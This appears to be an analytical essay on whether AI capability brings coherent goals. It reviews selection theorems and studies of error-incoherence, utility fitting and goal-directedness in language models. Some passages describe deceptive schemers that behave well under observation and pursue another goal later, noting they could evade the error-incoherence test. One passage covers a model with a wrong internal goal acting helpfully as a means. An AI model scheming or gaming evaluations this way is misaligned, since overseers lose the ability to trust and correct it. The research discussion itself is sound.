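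The theorems establish even less about goals. In the 2025 setting, someone gives the agent a new goal each time, so the agent needs neither a goal of its own nor consistent preferences. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the library, the station and the park with certainty. It goes to the library when told to go to either the library or the station, to the station when the options are the station and the park, and to the park when they are the park and the library. These choices are circular, but the robot's failure rate is zero. An agent can therefore meet the premise perfectly and contain an exact model of its world without being coherent across tasks.

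Applying the theorems also requires showing that real systems meet the premise. The 2025 theorem assumes that the rules of the environment never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes such as choosing the wrong one of Hutter's two doors. Bounding the failure rate is often easy for a single task, since a system that succeeds 80% of the time does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent, but it is difficult for a whole family of deep goals. The fact that a good score requires a world model also does not guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent can neither learn it nor achieve the score.

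### What selection favors

In *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for theorems about the kinds of agent favored by a selection process such as evolution, machine learning or a market. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives as examples a researcher who keeps some designs and discards others, and traders who prosper or go bankrupt. Nayebi presents the 2026 results as theorems of this type. If a process keeps only systems with low average regret on certain tasks, the survivors must have the structure those tasks require.

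Wentworth asks what kind of thing a goal is, which is a broader question than whether agents contain world models. A utility function might rate the outcomes of bets, states of the world or whole histories, while human goals seem to concern things that exist only in people's own models of the world. Coherence theorems usually assume an answer by starting with a set of outcomes to rank. An agent's goals may not even fit a single utility function. Wentworth cites an argument that agents with internal memory can be more like a committee, with several utility functions and a rule against any choice that is worse for one member and better for none.

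He also notes that such arguments do not deal with selection directly. They show that some other strategy would do better than an incoherent one. We expect selection to favor the better strategy, other things being equal, but it may not if that strategy is hard to find or if the incoherent strategy's loss never occurs in training. These same gaps weaken the argument from optimization pressure.

One reader objected that the program is too narrow because it studies the kinds of agents that selection produces, and powerful products of selection may not be agents. The reader would rather study optimization processes and whatever they construct. This objection matters because a theorem that assumes its subject has goals cannot show that selection produces goals.

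To support the convergence claim, a selection theorem would assume that a system succeeds at specified tasks and prove that its choices are consistent across them. The delivery robot example shows that success at every goal is too weak a premise. The system's score on the tasks would also have to fall when its choices conflict. For example, the score could include a deduction of the $500 that a clinic pays each time its system switches between texts and emails. A system with a high enough score could not keep switching, but its choices could still conflict wherever that didn't lower the score.

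## Studies that measure capability and coherence separately

A delivery robot can succeed at every goal even if its preferences are circular, so we have to observe real systems to learn whether capability and coherence increase together. Four studies have measured the two separately, and their results seem to conflict at first. In one, more capable language models had more consistent preferences, while in another, larger models' mistakes were sometimes less consistent.

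### A survey of animals, people, institutions and AI models

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey is the earliest and simplest of the four studies. He recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, which included machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. One person both listed the organisms and ranked by intelligence. None of the 14 ranked by both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

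The capability axis measured perceived intelligence, and raters were told to ignore how effectively an entity uses it. The coherence axis measured perceived coherence, which the question described in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Using separate raters made the two axes about as independent as a survey allows, because nobody's coherence rating could be influenced by having just rated the same entity's intelligence.

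Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This fits 1a3orn's doubt that capability brings coherence. The forum post *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* describes the correlation as strong for living things and machine learning models, and moderate for institutions.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they understood the question differently, and he calls the survey a pilot. The three descriptions can lead to different rankings of the same person. The doctor who divides the week sensibly between the hospital and the orchestra has no single simple goal, but does nothing self-undermining. A rater thinking of the utility function would rank the doctor low, while one thinking of hot messes would rank the doctor high.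 Sohl-Dickstein also notes that people may understand less of what clever creatures do. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, even though we can explain fewer of their actions.

The list of institutions could even have produced a correlation by itself. Suppose half of all companies are clever, half are coherent, the two qualities are unrelated, and a company becomes well known only if it has at least one of them. On a list of well-known companies, half of the clever ones will be coherent, but all of the others will be, because companies with neither quality are left out.

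Even if the trend is real, it does not imply that more intelligent systems get less done. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability triples while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness still more than doubles. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* adds that the US Congress, which the raters placed among the least coherent institutions, would still pursue useful intermediate aims if it had the power to achieve almost anything. These replies concern danger, but the survey is also weak evidence about convergence because it rests on six people's opinions about a word they understood differently.

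### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has only bias, while one that reads two kilos too high as often as two kilos too low has only variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes follow no pattern.

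The coding tasks give the easiest example. A program scores 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model writes the program 30 times and passes 24 times, an average of 0.8. Then

error = 0.2, bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, variance = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16,

and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. A model that fails the check every time has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0.

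The 80% in this example is also the pass rate because, for any single check that a model passes with probability p, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. The capability axis and the coherence axis are therefore not fully independent. If a model passes each of 100 checks half the time and its successor passes each of them 80% of the time, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% simply because the pass rate rose. Error-incoherence does add information about how the failures are spread across checks. A model that always passes 50 of the checks and always fails the other 50 also has a pass rate of 50%, but its error-incoherence is 0.

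For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues' main results use a formula based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. They found the same general pattern with squared errors.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

In the summer of 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On one question about disconnection, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

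Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. This held across the benchmarks and models they tested. Some readers thought the result obvious, because models usually reason for longer on harder questions. Everyone makes more slips on harder tasks, but difficulty does not make a model more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, so slips should account for a larger share of the error as tasks get harder.

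Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median reasoning length and found that the longer half was much less consistent, although about as accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the cause, but not every explanation unrelated to the model. Perhaps only one of the four choices in a chemistry question can be supported by a plausible two-line argument, while a page of reasoning can lead plausibly to any of them. Answers with longer reasoning would then vary more, whoever wrote them.

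Length of reasoning is not the same as capability, so the finding is relevant to the convergence claim only indirectly, in that people will give more capable systems longer tasks.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to vary capability itself. The larger models scored better. Error-incoherence fell as the models grew on easy general-knowledge questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though they call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate whatever the difficulty, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

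The arithmetic of pass rates could explain part of this. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question has no variance. Once a larger model gets that question right three times in ten, its error-incoherence on it is at least 30% by the squared-error measure, even though the larger model is more accurate. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split between easy and hard questions, and a critic pointed out that their error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups. Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

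### Networks that learn to walk downhill

The same study includes an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what the right goal was. They wrote a program that walks to the lowest point of a mathematical bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets the bowl's shape. The program always takes steps of the same length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its walks and trained networks to predict each next step. The smallest network had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million. Each network then walked 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

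Here capability is measured by the network's size, and larger networks also got closer to the lowest point. Bias is how far the average final position lies from b, and variance is the scatter of the final positions. As the networks grew, both fell, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

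Critics replied that the small networks' bias came from a lack of skill rather than a different goal. A hiker who always gets too tired to go on a mile short of the summit has a large bias, but was still trying to reach the summit. The same objection applies to the benchmarks, since a model with a common misconception about chemistry will make the same mistake 30 times without pursuing a goal. Low error-incoherence is therefore poor evidence that a system has a goal of its own.

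The researchers also reduced error-incoherence without changing the model. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging four answers lowers error-incoherence from 80% to 50%, and averaging 16 lowers it to 20%. This is less useful for actions in the world, such as sending an email, because they can't be averaged. Larger reasoning budgets also lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's short and long answers to the same question.

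### A nearly perfect machine with a high score for incoherence

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a bias of 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 10⁻³. Its total error is about one in a thousand, so it almost always does what the test requires. But nearly all of that error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 100%. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0%, and the post says a rock is also extremely coherent by this definition.

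One of the authors accepted the point about the broken model and said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what it should do. He defended the measure's purpose by saying that developers already work hard to reduce the total error, and the study is about what the remaining failures look like. He argued that if the nearly perfect model does go wrong, its copies will probably go wrong in different ways, which is safer than a thousand copies working toward the same bad outcome.

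That defense holds only if the test includes the situations that matter. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the study basically assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well when watched and pursue another goal later. The author answered that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because they would lead to the same unwanted outcome every time. This is true of failures that somebody observes, but a schemer that gave good answers throughout the test, apart from a few random slips, would show high error-incoherence there and act with complete consistency afterward.

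A perfect strategy is sometimes inconsistent. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. This wins a third of the time and, if only wins count as successes, has an error-incoherence of one third. A player who always chooses rock against an opponent who always chooses paper loses every game but has an error-incoherence of 0.

After these exchanges, Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "coherence" on its own had caused confusion, and they introduced the term "error-incoherence" when they revised the paper and its blog post. In the post, they now describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and conclude that scale alone does not reliably make errors more coherent. They also acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended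 goals. Stated this way, the result contradicts a claim that larger models always fail more systematically, but not the claim that they come to have consistent preferences, which the study did not measure.

### Choosing between a parrot and property rights

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did measure preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They usually measured capability by a model's score on MMLU, the same general-knowledge test. That score doesn't depend on any preference, so the definitions allow a model to score high on capability and low on coherence, or the reverse.

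The researchers put each pair in both orders, counted the answers and fitted utilities to them. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. A good fit means that one set of utilities accounts for choices across the whole list. The fit improved steadily with scale.

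They also counted circular preferences among triples of outcomes. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of all triples. The figure for the largest models was below 1%. Much of such a decline could come from steadier answers rather than a better-ordered ranking. A model that follows a fixed ranking in 90% of its choices produces circles in 9% of triples, and one that follows the same ranking in 99% of its choices produces them in just under 1%.

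The study averages a model's choices over both orders of the options. The clinic's system always chose whichever kind of reminder the request named first, so its average would be half for each kind. It would look undecided, although each of its answers was perfectly predictable. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a model prefers when the wording doesn't interfere, but it is a weaker guide to how consistently the model will act when a real client words the request one way.

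Beyond simple pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare uncertain prospects, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028. They checked whether each prospect's utility matched the average utility of its possible outcomes, such as particular candidates winning, weighted by probability. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −67.6%. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but in up to 40% of cases the utilities did not predict the model's free answer.

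The study also offers some evidence about resemblance in structure. The researchers could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses that information to choose. Similarly, the theorems about world models do not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

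Other results in the same study look less like convergence on an ideal agent. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting can also make choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a payment due in t months is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t. Then $1,000 today is better than $1,100 next month, which is worth only $917. But $1,100 in 13 months is worth $306, while $1,000 in 12 months is worth $294, so the chooser prefers the larger payment. A year later, if the same curve still applies, the chooser switches to the $1,000. The study compared only immediate payments with later ones, so it did not observe such a reversal. A model could pass the study's test for circular preferences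 and still behave this way.

A model's choices can also conflict with its stated principles. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly. One set of utilities can fit a model's choices well without fitting all its statements about its values.

The upward trend may also reflect better reading, since both axes depend on reading short texts and picking a letter. A weak model that confuses the options will score low on MMLU and also give erratic preferences. The correlation would still be real, but we could not use it to predict that coherence will keep rising among models that all read perfectly well, which are the models the convergence claim is about. The models also learned from overlapping data, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest is why larger models' utilities resemble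 one another.

### Doing as well as one can

A system with consistent preferences may still not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance).

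A score of 1 means the model does everything it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The formula still refers to an ideal, but one with the model's own limitations.

The researchers gave models colored-block problems in text form. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and a model could measure it any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Two random blocks reach 15 centimeters on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17, but its towers average only 16.5. It has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 75%. A less capable model that could average only 16 scores 100% if its towers do average 16.

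The researchers tested each of a model's skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. Capability is measured by performance on the separate skills, and coherence by the share of that simulated potential that the model uses. Because coherence is measured relative to the model's own potential, a more skilled model does not automatically score higher on it.

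Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build prescribed towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the design.

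The models' capabilities were not strongly related to their goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something lasting about each model. The researchers also tried changing one model's prompt. Encouraging it to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level that its skills allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance.

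The method does not separate skill from effort perfectly. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, the researchers will underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. A model may also fail to see how the parts of a task fit together, although this appears to have been rare, based on the logs. And a low score shows that a model pursued the goal in its instructions weakly, but it may still have pursued another goal effectively. For example, developers may have trained it to finish quickly, and measuring each block once could serve that aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that a system with the wrong internal goal may behave helpfully because this serves its purpose. It argues that behavioral success therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment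 as systems become more capable.

### One upgrade and three verdicts

The trends in these studies come from different sets of models, none newer than the summer of 2025, so we can't compare them model by model. But a single system could show all of these trends at once. Suppose a clinic replaces the AI system that books its appointments. The old version handles 50 of 100 kinds of booking correctly every time and gets the other 50 wrong every time. The new version gets each kind right 90% of the time. Random booking would succeed 10% of the time.

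When the clinic's manager asks about reminders, the old version prefers texts to emails, emails to phone calls, and phone calls to texts. The new version always ranks texts first and phone calls last. Tests of single skills show that the old version does as well as it can. The new version could reach 98% if it checked the calendar twice before every booking, but on a busy day it often checks only once.

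| | Old version | New version | Change in coherence by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 50% | 90% | (capability) |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 90% | Falls |
| Circular preferences about reminders | Yes | No | Rises |
| Goal-directedness | 100% | 91% | Falls |

The measures in the table cover different things: whether mistakes repeat, whether choices fit one ranking, and whether the system uses the skills it has. The results therefore don't contradict each other. For example, the taxi passenger who rides the same circle every day shows no variance in behavior, yet no ranking of the cities fits that behavior.

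Which measure matters depends on the version of the convergence claim. For someone who wants to apply a theorem about utility maximizers, the new system's consistent ranking of reminders is mildly encouraging evidence. Someone who also expects the system to pursue that ranking as effectively as it can needs it to be highly goal-directed, and the upgrade made it less so. Error-incoherence is the relevant row for whether a thousand copies would all make the same mistake on the same morning.
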